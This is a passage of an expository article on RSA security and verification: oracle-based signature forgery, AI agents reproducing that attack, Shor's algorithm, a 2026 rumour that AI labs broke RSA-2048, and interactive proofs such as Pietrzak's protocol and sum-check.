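The method in Rabin's proof can also be used to attack his scheme. If Alice's device will return square roots of whatever numbers Eve sends it, Eve can use it as the machine in the proof and factor the key after about two tries. The scheme needs careful message formatting to prevent this, so the proof of equivalence did not make it simply the better choice.

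Theorists have found evidence both for and against the idea that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan gave evidence in 1998 that breaking RSA with a small public exponent may be easier. They showed that any algebraic conversion of a certain kind, which turns a method of breaking RSA into a method of factoring, could itself be made into a fast factoring algorithm. Divesh Aggarwal and Ueli Maurer showed in 2009 that the two problems are equally hard for algorithms that only add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare remainders modulo n. The number field sieve falls outside their theorem because it treats remainders as ordinary whole numbers and looks for smooth ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out a sieve that finds roots without finding factors.

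### The forged signatures of September 2026

Antoine Joux, David Naccache and Emmanuel Thomé described a sieve like that in 2007, for attackers who have some help. In September 2026, Nadia Heninger and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and the French research institute Inria reported using the idea to forge signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it.

The attacker has help from an oracle, a service or device that applies the private key to any number it receives, with no hashing or padding. In outline, the attacker collects the oracle's signatures on many numbers, then uses a version of the number field sieve to find a way to combine some of them into the signature on a new message. This is possible because the product of two signatures is the signature on the product of the two numbers.

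*Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA* reports that the attacker no longer needs the oracle after 2³² requests, or about 4.3 billion. The team's oracle was a commercial hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. The main computation took 1,380 core-years, and each further signature takes about 180 core-years, or roughly a week on 10,000 cores.

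According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026), factoring a 1,024-bit key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. The usual comparison is in operations, and Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the figures for four key lengths:

| Key length in bits | Operations to factor the key | Operations to forge with an oracle |
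|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹¹⁹ |

Going from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁵ reduces the work by a factor of about 33,000, but going from 500,000 or a million core-years to 1,380 reduces it by a factor of only 360 to 725. The smaller reduction is probably the better guide, because the figures in the middle column are conventional security ratings, while the core-years are closer to what somebody would have to pay for.

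It is still a large saving, but longer keys remain impractical to break. At 2,048 bits the attack needs about 2²⁵ times as many operations as at 1,024, which would take roughly 46 billion core-years. TechSpot notes that security agencies call for at least 128 bits of security (2¹²⁸ operations), and that 2,048-bit keys fall short of this under the attack. However, their ratings in the table were already below 128 bits before the attack.

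The conditions are also hard to meet. Most systems pad what they sign, and common padded signatures don't give an attacker the required kind of oracle. The main exception is blind signatures. Bob multiplies his message by rᵉ for a random r, Alice signs the product, and Bob divides the result by r to get a valid signature on his message. Alice never sees the message, so she can't insist on a particular format.

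Apple and Cloudflare use blind signatures in Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people show a website that they are legitimate visitors without identifying themselves. The Russian magazine Xakep reports that an attack on Privacy Pass would need about 2⁴³ tokens, nearly nine trillion, which Heninger compared to the traffic Cloudflare normally handles in a day. Most Privacy Pass systems also change their keys regularly, which gives an attacker less time to collect the tokens.

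Cryptographers disagreed about how surprising the result was. Karsten Nohl, quoted by TechSpot, said it would be a conceptual breakthrough if it survived peer review, since people had thought RSA was as hard to break as factoring. Schneier replied in effect that the idea dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new, which seems right. The RSA problem also remains open, because it gives the attacker only the public key, while Heninger's team had billions of answers computed with the private key. The work does show that an attacker can forge a system's signatures without learning its private key if the system lets strangers use that key freely for a while.

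As with Lu's factor, a quick check confirms that a forged signature is valid but not how the team made it. They had a device that would sign whatever they sent it, so the device could have produced the signature. An outsider could test the claim of forgery by choosing the message after the team had given up access to the device.

### DeepMind's repeat of the attack

Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers at San Diego and Inria, released two related papers in November 2026. For the first, two AI agents repeated the forgery on the same key and cut the computing time from 1,380 core-years to 391. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed the bugs without manual debugging by a human. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores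 and 16 GPUs, compared with five months for the original.

The gain came mostly from better code and better-organised runs, as with September's factoring records. The agents also had an easier setting than Heninger's team, since they used a software stand-in for the signing device and a test problem known in advance.

The same paper extends the attack to some padded signatures. If the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the block the device signs, one common kind of padding no longer makes forgery harder. The attack doesn't apply to a device that does its own hashing of the document. For shorter hashes, including the widely used SHA-256, DeepMind estimates its method is about 1,600 times faster than the previous one, but nobody has run the new method at a realistic key size.

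*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* ("Outdated encryption cracked in seconds") reports a 1,600-fold speed-up, but DeepMind's actual run took days and was only 3.5 times more efficient than its predecessor.

The second paper is about factoring many keys of the same length. An attacker would first do one large computation, which takes about as much work as breaking a single 1,024-bit key. According to Antipov, each further key would then take about a thirtieth of the usual work, so a hundred keys would take about as much work as four or five do now. This estimate also comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the algorithm. It still matters for judging old keys, because an owner who thinks nobody would spend millions on their key may be wrong if the attacker can spread the cost over thousands of keys.

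Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that neither paper threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more. The US standards agency NIST has long barred signing with 1,024-bit keys, though it still allows people to check old signatures made with them.

### Shor's algorithm and the time left

Shor's algorithm is the only known method that would break RSA at every practical size, and it needs a large quantum computer. It looks for a repeating pattern in remainders. When 3, 3², 3³ and so on are divided by 3233, the remainders repeat every 260 steps, so 3²⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1. Halfway through this cycle, 3¹³⁰ leaves remainder 794, the same number that Eve got from the private exponent, and it gives the factor 61 as before. As with Eve's method, some starting numbers fail and others have to be tried.

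An ordinary computer can easily do every step except finding the length of the pattern. For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is normally far too long to step through. A quantum computer can hold a combination of a vast number of exponents and compute the remainders for all of them together, but reading the result would give just one of them at random. Shor's algorithm therefore first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions that don't fit the pattern's length mostly cancel out. A measurement then gives a number from which ordinary arithmetic can usually recover the length.

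The quantum part of the algorithm takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of bits. In Schneier's summary, a later variant by Oded Regev lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, though its original form needs many more qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The machine doesn't have to be reliable every time, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, and its owner can run it again if they are wrong.

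Errors during a run are a much bigger obstacle. Physical qubits are noisy, so engineers must combine many of them to get one dependable qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million noisy qubits, with a running time of under a week, using the same assumptions about the hardware.

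Gidney mainly showed that a smaller machine could do the job by running longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million for a week is 168 million. The million and the week are both upper limits, so the real total may be lower. The reduction in size still matters a great deal if size is the engineers' main constraint.

Estimates of how many qubits a machine would need have kept falling. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives 100,000 for a design that the start-up Iceberg Quantum published in February 2026, and 10,000 for later work by the Californian company Oratomic. These figures rest on different designs and hardware assumptions, so extrapolating from them would not reliably predict when RSA could be broken. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can run the algorithm on a 2,048-bit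 number.

A low qubit count can mean very little if the running time is unknown. In a paper that Schneier discussed in January 2023, Chinese researchers factored numbers of up to 48 bits with ten qubits and estimated that 372 might be enough to challenge a 2,048-bit key. Their method built on Schnorr's, and they conceded that its quantum speed-up was unclear. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take a miracle for the new method to beat Schnorr's running on a laptop.

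In August 2024, without waiting for a firm date, NIST published its first three standards for public-key cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. That November, it released a draft proposing to deprecate 2,048-bit RSA after 2030, which would let people keep using it at their own risk, and to disallow RSA at every key length after 2035. Two of the three standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody has proved those problems hard either.

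Encryption needs replacing before a quantum computer can break it, since an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. Signatures have a different problem, because once somebody can factor Alice's key, a backdated forgery will pass the check just as her old signatures do. To show that a contract is genuine, its holder will then need other evidence that the signature existed before the key could be factored, such as a copy lodged with a third party at the time.

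## The rumour of November 2026 that RSA-2048 had been broken

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company could already break 2,048-bit RSA without a quantum computer. Nobody has published any evidence for it. But on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, without naming the affected systems. The name RSA-2048 adds to the confusion because people use it both for keys of that length and for one 617-digit number on RSA Laboratories' old list. Nobody has published that number's factors.

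### How the rumour spread

Alex Thorn, head of research at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, searched for the source of the rumour. According to Coin-Turk's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı*, the earliest post he found, from 15 November, was about ECDSA, Bitcoin's signature scheme, rather than RSA. A user on X had heard that an AI lab had broken ECDSA and offered this as a reason for falling prices. On 21 November another user hinted that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm was close, based on what a friend claimed to have heard from inside a lab. None of the people Thorn traced said they had seen a proof.

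The rumour became more credible on 24 November, when Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, mentioned it in a comment on his blog. OpenAI and Anthropic had just released claimed proofs of a well-known conjecture. Aaronson wrote that he had heard "many, many rumors that one or both labs are sitting on Factoring in P", meaning a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but that he didn't know how much to believe them. He later crossed the comment out and, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA*, asked people not to cite it as confirmation.

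Aaronson withdrew only some of his claims. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), he wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain", from several sources he trusted, that the labs had results that would break some cryptography in use, though he didn't know which. On 27 November he wrote that he had specific information that they would soon release a major theoretical result in codebreaking, which would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. He had also heard more alarming rumours, but had no specific information about them.

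Many readers missed these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that on 28 November an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted a rumour that a lab had "cracked 2048-bit RSA". Elon Musk replied the next day, "I've heard this from a few people." He didn't name the lab or the people, and they could all have been repeating Aaronson's withdrawn comment.

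On 30 November Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said its cryptographers were examining the claim and it would give no further assessment until they had finished. Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) noted that no AI lab had publicly made the claim. On 29 November, 21 cryptographers, including Dan Boneh, launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise researchers on how to disclose a break and whom to warn. The timing looked suspicious, and so did the fact that Weis, who had factored RSA-896 at Anthropic, shared the group's website. He then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic.

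### Anthropic's lattice papers

That evening Anthropic published four papers of results it had found with unreleased Claude models. The papers were about lattices, the basis of two of the standards meant to replace RSA, and not about RSA itself.

In a typical lattice system, the secret is a list of numbers, and the public key gives many equations that the secret almost satisfies. If the equations were exact, ordinary algebra would recover the secret, but small random errors make recovery infeasible, as far as anyone knows. To keep keys short, the standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) use structured equations, where one row of coefficients determines several others. An attacker might be able to exploit that structure.

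The quantum algorithm in Anthropic's main paper exploits it to solve certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the key length but much more slowly than an exponential. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reproduces Anthropic's announcement, which said that the algorithm beats known methods only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At real key lengths it is far slower. Anthropic also reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and said the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

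The review group agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and advised people to keep moving to them. Daniele Micciancio, a member of the group, pointed out in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that stopping would leave companies with older methods such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

The main paper matches what Aaronson had predicted on 27 November, but not his claim two days earlier about breaking systems in use.

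### The hash of the paper's title

Hours before the papers came out, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said that he had a copy of the result and that it did not concern RSA. So that people could check this later, he posted a SHA3-256 hash of the paper's title, a string of 64 characters beginning 560296b3. (thezvi's timeline credits the hash to Charles Hoskinson, a day earlier, but the post reproduced by Freedom Bunker is Kobeissi's.)

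Cryptographers call this a commitment. It should be binding, so that Kobeissi can't later produce a different title with the same hash, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the title before he reveals it. SHA3-256 is binding as far as anyone knows. But it hides a title only if nobody can guess the title, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the hashes. Bob's unpadded RSA message had the same weakness.

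Within an hour, the security researcher Michael Debono posted a title beginning "Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices". The Block computed the title's hash, and it matched Kobeissi's. Debono thanked "my close friend gemini", presumably Google's AI model. He may have guessed the title with its help or started from a leak, but the hash matches either way.

The match proved that the hash had been made from exactly that title, since a wrong title would have about a one in 10^77 chance of matching. It did not prove that Kobeissi had read anything beyond the title, or that the paper's theorems were correct. It gave some support to his statement that the result did not concern RSA, but only because the title was about lattices.

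Kobeissi could have kept the title hidden by adding a long random string to it before hashing, then publishing the string later. Hashing the whole paper would have been better, because nobody could have guessed the text and a match would have shown that he had all of it. But changing a single comma before publication would have changed the hash.

Commitments can also mislead when people choose which ones to open. Someone could post hashes of fifty predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

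### What the NSA notice was about

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

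At first, only an unnamed US official, quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, said the notice concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a joint statement, which Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) dates to 5 December. In the text OpenAI published, the companies said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They had reported these to the government and were not publishing their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards.

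Both companies have said publicly that they found something, and the US government takes it seriously. Outsiders can't check what they found, and neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings affect RSA.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed. According to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*, he advised people to treat anything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves as affected. (Elliptic-curve systems include a version of Diffie and Hellman's exchange that uses points on a curve instead of remainders.) But the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the NSA's guidance points to 256-bit elliptic curves. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* reports that he noted the guidance does not describe RSA as compromised. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced a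 move away from P-256, one of those curves. Kobeissi, quoted in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, still called it a hypothesis that 256-bit curves are broken.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that for systems that can't yet switch, the NSA falls back on a 2015 list that includes RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. The NSA probably wouldn't recommend RSA if it thought someone could break it at every key length. This is weaker evidence about 2,048-bit keys, which the list already excluded. Wang also cites a Financial Times report that the discovery doesn't affect RSA. Elliptic curves therefore seem the likelier target, and Prince may have included RSA as a precaution.

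### How to show that someone can factor

A lab that could factor 2,048-bit numbers could prove it by posting a number of about 309 digits, one of the factors of RSA-2048. Craig Gidney suggested this test for the Chinese claim about 372 qubits. Drehling reports in *Verschlüsselung* that Gidney said the simplest thing would be for IBM to run the algorithm on its own quantum computer and try to factor RSA-2048.

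For a factorisation to be evidence of a new threat, the number has to be too large for known methods. In 2019 the start-up Crown Sterling factored a 256-bit key in about 50 seconds on a laptop in front of an audience. heise online's *l+f* reports that the security expert Robert Graham then showed that a free program could factor any 256-bit key in about 100 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. Crown Sterling's factors were correct, but they were not evidence that its method was new or could threaten real keys.

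RSA-2048 is large enough, but someone could have kept a copy of its factors, as with RSA-260. A sceptic can rule this out by generating two random 1,024-bit primes and publishing only their product. If the lab returns the primes, the sceptic can multiply them and know that they didn't come from an old leak. Other people would have to trust that the sceptic hadn't passed the primes on, so it would help if several sceptics with no connection to the lab each supplied a number. Asking for a hundred factorisations within a day would also show that the method took little computation.

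### Proving knowledge of factors without revealing them

Publishing the factors of a throwaway number harms nobody, but publishing the factors of a bank's public key would let anyone impersonate the bank. A lab could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier (the party deciding whether to accept a claim) that the claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

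Suppose the prover claims to know the factors of 3233. The verifier could square a random number, such as 65, send the remainder 992 and ask for a square root. Someone who knows the factors can find one easily, but revealing it would give the factors away half the time, as with Rabin's scheme. The prover therefore finds a root, say 118, and proves that they know it without revealing it, in repeated rounds:

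1. The prover picks a random number, say 10, and sends its square, 100.
2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals 10, and the verifier checks that its square is 100.
4. On tails, the prover reveals 10 × 118 = 1180, and the verifier checks that 1180² and 100 × 992 leave the same remainder on division by 3233. Both leave 2210.

A prover who could answer both ways would know the root, because dividing one answer by the other gives it (1180 divided by 10 is 118). Someone who doesn't know a root can prepare for heads or for tails, but not both, so they fail each round with probability at least a half. Their chance of passing forty rounds is less than one in a trillion.

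In each round the verifier sees either a random number or the root multiplied by a random number, so they can't work out the root. They could also have written a convincing record of the exchange on their own, by choosing the coin flips first and working backwards. A lab could therefore convince a government official in private without giving the official anything that would convince someone else.

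In a full version, the verifier must first use the same method to show that they know a square root of 992. Otherwise they could use the prover to find out whether some other number has a square root.

By Rabin's argument, someone who can find roots like this can factor 3233. The proof doesn't show how the prover got the factors, so the number has to come from a sceptic or an unsolved challenge. It also reveals to the verifier that the prover has the factors, which may be the fact a lab most wants to keep secret.

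### Fast in theory and fast in practice

The claims "factoring in P" and "cracked 2048-bit RSA" could each be true without the other. By the conventional rating given earlier, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 2¹¹² operations. A new algorithm that took n¹¹ operations for an n-bit number would run in polynomial time, but since 2,048 is 2¹¹, it would need 2¹²¹ operations for such a key, about 500 times as many as the known method. It would be faster than the known method for long enough numbers, but it would not break any key in use today. Conversely, a much faster version of the number field sieve might break 2,048-bit keys without running in polynomial time.

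The two claims also need different evidence. Factoring a fresh 2,048-bit number shows that someone can factor numbers of that length, but no collection of factored numbers can prove that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, because the definition covers numbers of every length. The polynomial-time claim needs a mathematical proof, which experts have to read.

Schnorr's 2021 paper claimed a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Drehling reports that the Google cryptographer Sophie Schmieg found many mathematical inconsistencies in it and no conclusive proof. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was surprised that Schnorr had not demonstrated the method at anything close to real key sizes. But a correct polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to demonstrate, so someone had to find the gaps in the proof to reject the theorem, as Schmieg did.

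### Why no test could show the rumour false

A lab that can factor 2,048-bit numbers can prove it by factoring one that a sceptic chooses. No such test can show that a lab lacks the ability, because a lab that doesn't answer may have no method or may be keeping one secret.

The lack of an announcement is therefore poor evidence that RSA-2048 is unbroken. On 1 December, Prince told Fortune that none of the breakthroughs announced so far would compromise modern encryption, but that labs would not publish such a result straight away because it would be too sensitive (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). The next day he said that he had been briefed on something and that it was "a big deal". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins had argued that a real break of RSA would be a major security crisis. It might be, but only once attackers used it or the public found out.

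A public denial would be better than silence, but it would rest only on the lab's word and cover only that lab. The BSI can report that its experts found no sign of a break, but it can't rule out a method that nobody has shown them.

There is also no known certificate that nobody can factor a given number. A Pratt certificate can show that a number is prime, but RSA-2048 is composite, so a certificate for it would have to show that no feasible method finds its factors. Even a proof that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm would not be enough, because it would describe how the work grows as numbers get longer, and some method could still be fast at 2,048 bits.

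People can collect a record of failed attempts. The review group asked AI labs to report which systems they had tried to break, which they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each. If several labs reported large, competent but unsuccessful efforts to factor long numbers, people would have more reason to trust RSA, though the reports would cover only the methods those labs had tried.

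## Interactive proofs, which check computations that leave no short certificate

A computer can learn that a number is composite without finding a factor that could serve as a certificate. This happens routinely in the search for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2^P − 1, where P must itself be prime. Since 1996, volunteers in the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) have tested candidates on their own computers and reported results to a central server. In October 2024 GIMPS announced that 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits, is prime.

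The volunteers' computers first look for small factors. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* uses 2^23 − 1 as an example. Five steps of repeated squaring show that 2^23 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 47, so 47 divides 2^23 − 1. Anyone can repeat those steps in a minute. The check stays quick for numbers with millions of digits, because the checker works only with remainders and never writes out the full number.

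If the computer finds no small factor, it runs a much longer test. Since 2018 this has usually been a version of the Fermat test described earlier, which relies on the fact that if N = 2^P − 1 is prime, 3^(N+1) leaves remainder 3² = 9 when divided by N. Because N + 1 is 2^P, the computer can reach that power by starting with 3 and squaring P times. Any remainder other than 9 proves N composite. For the 2024 prime, this means 136 million squarings of numbers with up to 41 million digits.

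When the result isn't 9, the volunteer has a very long remainder and no factor. Nobody can tell from the remainder whether the computer made a mistake in the hundred-millionth squaring. Before 2018, GIMPS used the Lucas–Lehmer test, a long chain of squarings, and about 1.5% of runs were wrong even when the computer had reported no serious error. A mistake could make a prime look composite, so GIMPS reran every test on another computer and compared the last 64 bits of the results. The second run took as long as the first and usually came about eight years later. In September 2025 the project finished double-checking every candidate below 2^77,232,917 − 1, a prime it had found seven and a half years earlier.

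### Checking a chain of squarings by halves

In 2020 GIMPS adopted proofs that use a protocol by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. The prover, here the volunteer's computer, has to show that squaring x a certain number of times gives y. The verifier has to check this without doing all the squarings.

Let N = 2^11 − 1 = 2047. Squaring 3 four times, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time, gives 9, 81, 420 and 358. The prover claims that the final result is 358.

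1. The prover sends the halfway value, 81. There are now two shorter claims: squaring 3 twice gives 81, and squaring 81 twice gives 358.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and uses it to combine the claims. The new starting value is 3⁵ × 81, which leaves remainder 1260, and the new final value is 81⁵ × 358, which leaves 947.
3. The verifier now only has to check that squaring 1260 twice gives 947. The remainders are 1175 and then 947, so it does.

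The combination works because the square of a product is the product of the squares. With a longer chain, the prover and verifier repeat the first two steps, and each round halves the number of squarings left.

If 358 were wrong, no halfway value could make both of the shorter claims true. The combined claim would then normally be false too, because only a lucky random number could make the errors cancel. The verifier would find the mismatch when it did the remaining squarings.

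Eight rounds leave the verifier 1/256 of the squarings, or about 0.4%, which fits GIMPS's figure of about 0.5% of the work of a second test. For a number as long as the 2024 prime, that is about 530,000 squarings instead of 136 million. The volunteer's computer must save intermediate results to produce the halfway values, so each extra round halves the verifier's work but doubles the disk space. Eight rounds for a number of that length need 256 saved values of 17 megabytes each, or about 4.4 gigabytes. GIMPS's *New features in Version 30.1/30.2/30.3 of prime95.exe* also warns volunteers that they will have to upload a large proof file.

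GIMPS expected the proofs to nearly double its throughput in the long run. By April 2021 the proofs had saved it tens of thousands of future double-checks, and GIMPS stopped assigning new candidates to the Lucas–Lehmer test.

The volunteer's computer derives the random numbers from a hash of the messages so far, instead of waiting for a verifier to send them. This technique is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover has to fix the halfway value before computing the hash, so it can't choose the value to suit the random number.

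GIMPS says the proof "cannot be faked", but *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček, Pietrzak and colleagues, says it catches only hardware errors and other honest mistakes. The weakness arises because the square of −1 is 1. Suppose a dishonest volunteer changes the sign of both the final result and the halfway value. If the random number is odd, the two sign changes cancel in the new final value, and the next squaring removes the sign change from the new starting value. The combined claim is then true although the original was false, so the verifier accepts it.

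Hoffmann and colleagues show that a volunteer could use this weakness to certify a prime as composite in PrimeGrid, a similar project that searches for primes of the form k × 2^n + 1. The organisers of both projects knew about it and used the proofs mainly to catch hardware errors, but a saboteur could still delay the discovery of a prime by years.

The paper gives a version for PrimeGrid's numbers in which even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of cheating successfully. For a prime that takes 31 million multiplications to test, the prover does 13,188 extra multiplications (0.04% more work) and the verifier does 10,046. The proof is about 102 megabytes.

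### What random questions add

Someone checking an NP certificate only reads what the prover has written. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced along with zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier tests a claim by asking the prover random questions. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

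Random questions can help check claims that something doesn't exist. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) describes a test for the claim that a number has no square root modulo n. Suppose the prover claims that 2 has no square root modulo 3233. The prover could prove that a root exists by showing it, but can't prove that none exists that way. Revealing the factors of 3233 would settle the claim, but the prover may want to keep them secret.

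The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and secretly flips a coin. On heads the verifier sends 10² = 100, and on tails 2 × 100 = 200. The prover, who knows the factors, can work out whether the number has a square root. If 2 has no root, then 100 has one and 200 doesn't, so the prover can always name the coin flip. If 2 did have a root, both numbers would have roots, and the verifier would be equally likely to send any given square after heads or tails, so even a prover with unlimited computing power could only guess. The chance of guessing twenty flips correctly is about one in a million.

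### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

Sometimes the verifier needs only randomness, not a conversation. In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast randomised way to check a product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, and no known method checks the answer with certainty faster than multiplying them again.

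Raskhodnikova (2022) describes the check in *Randomness in Computing*. To test whether A × B = C, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes B × r, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with C × r. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so the three products take 3n². For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

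Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose someone claims that the last entry is 51. If r is (1, 1), then B × r is (11, 15), and multiplying by A gives (41, 93). Multiplying the claimed product by r gives (41, 94), so the verifier rejects it. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the mistake, because the second column, which contains it, is multiplied by zero.

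A wrong product passes for at most half of the possible columns r. If an entry of C is wrong, changing only the entry of r that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row, so the difference can't be zero both times. Repeating the check k times with fresh random columns reduces the chance of missing a mistake to at most 2^−k. Forty repetitions bring that chance below one in a trillion and take about 1% of the work of multiplying the 10,000-row matrices again.

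The verifier has to choose r after the prover has committed to C. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C.

### The sum-check protocol, step by step

Freivalds's check works only for matrix products. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, checks the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to zero or one. Many other computations can be rewritten as sums of this kind.

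Take g(x, y) = 2x² + xy + y. The prover claims that its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 7. They are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the claim is true. The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo 101.

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown, X. This gives 2X² + (2X² + X + 1) = 4X² + X + 1, which the prover sends.
2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 7.
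3. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 5. The polynomial gives 100 + 5 + 1 = 106, which leaves remainder 5. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) leaves remainder 5.
4. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 50 + 6Y.
5. The verifier puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1, gets 50 and 56, and confirms that their sum, 106, leaves remainder 5.
6. The verifier picks a random value for Y, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 50 + 18 = 68. The verifier computes g(5, 3) = 50 + 15 + 3 = 68 directly from the definition of g, and accepts.

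Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 8. The correct polynomial would fail at step 2, so the prover must send a different one, such as 4X² + 2X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 7, which add up to 8. At X = 5 it gives 111, which leaves remainder 10, while the true sum g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) leaves remainder 5. The prover must therefore send another false polynomial, such as 50 + 11Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 111. At Y = 3 this gives 83. The verifier computes g(5, 3), gets 68, and rejects the claim.

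A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a value at which a false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values, so the chance is at most 2/101 in the round for x (degree 2) and 1/101 in the round for y (degree 1). The overall bound is 3/101, or about 3%. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives the general bound as the sum of the degrees divided by the number of possible random values. Replacing 101 with the Mersenne prime 2^61 − 1 lowers the bound to about one in 10^18.

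The protocol saves the verifier no work when there are only two variables, because adding up four values is easier than running it. With thirty variables there are over a billion values to add up, but the verifier reads only thirty short polynomials and evaluates g once.

### From logical formulas to any program

Sum-check can be applied to logic by treating true as 1 and false as 0. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These rules turn a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination of true and false values that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other combination. The sum of the polynomial over all combinations is therefore the number that satisfy the formula. A prover can show that no combination does by proving that this sum is 0. Nobody knows a short certificate for this kind of claim in general.

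Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, soon extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. Thaler's *Modern Verifiable Computation* credits the theorem to both Shamir and Lund's group. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time.

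PSPACE includes the problem of deciding who wins many board games, provided the rules limit the number of moves. If White could force a win within a million moves on the thousand-by-thousand chessboard mentioned earlier, a powerful enough prover could convince a verifier that White can do so. The verifier would ask about the values of a polynomial that encodes the game, at points chosen at random, and wouldn't have to follow Black's possible replies.

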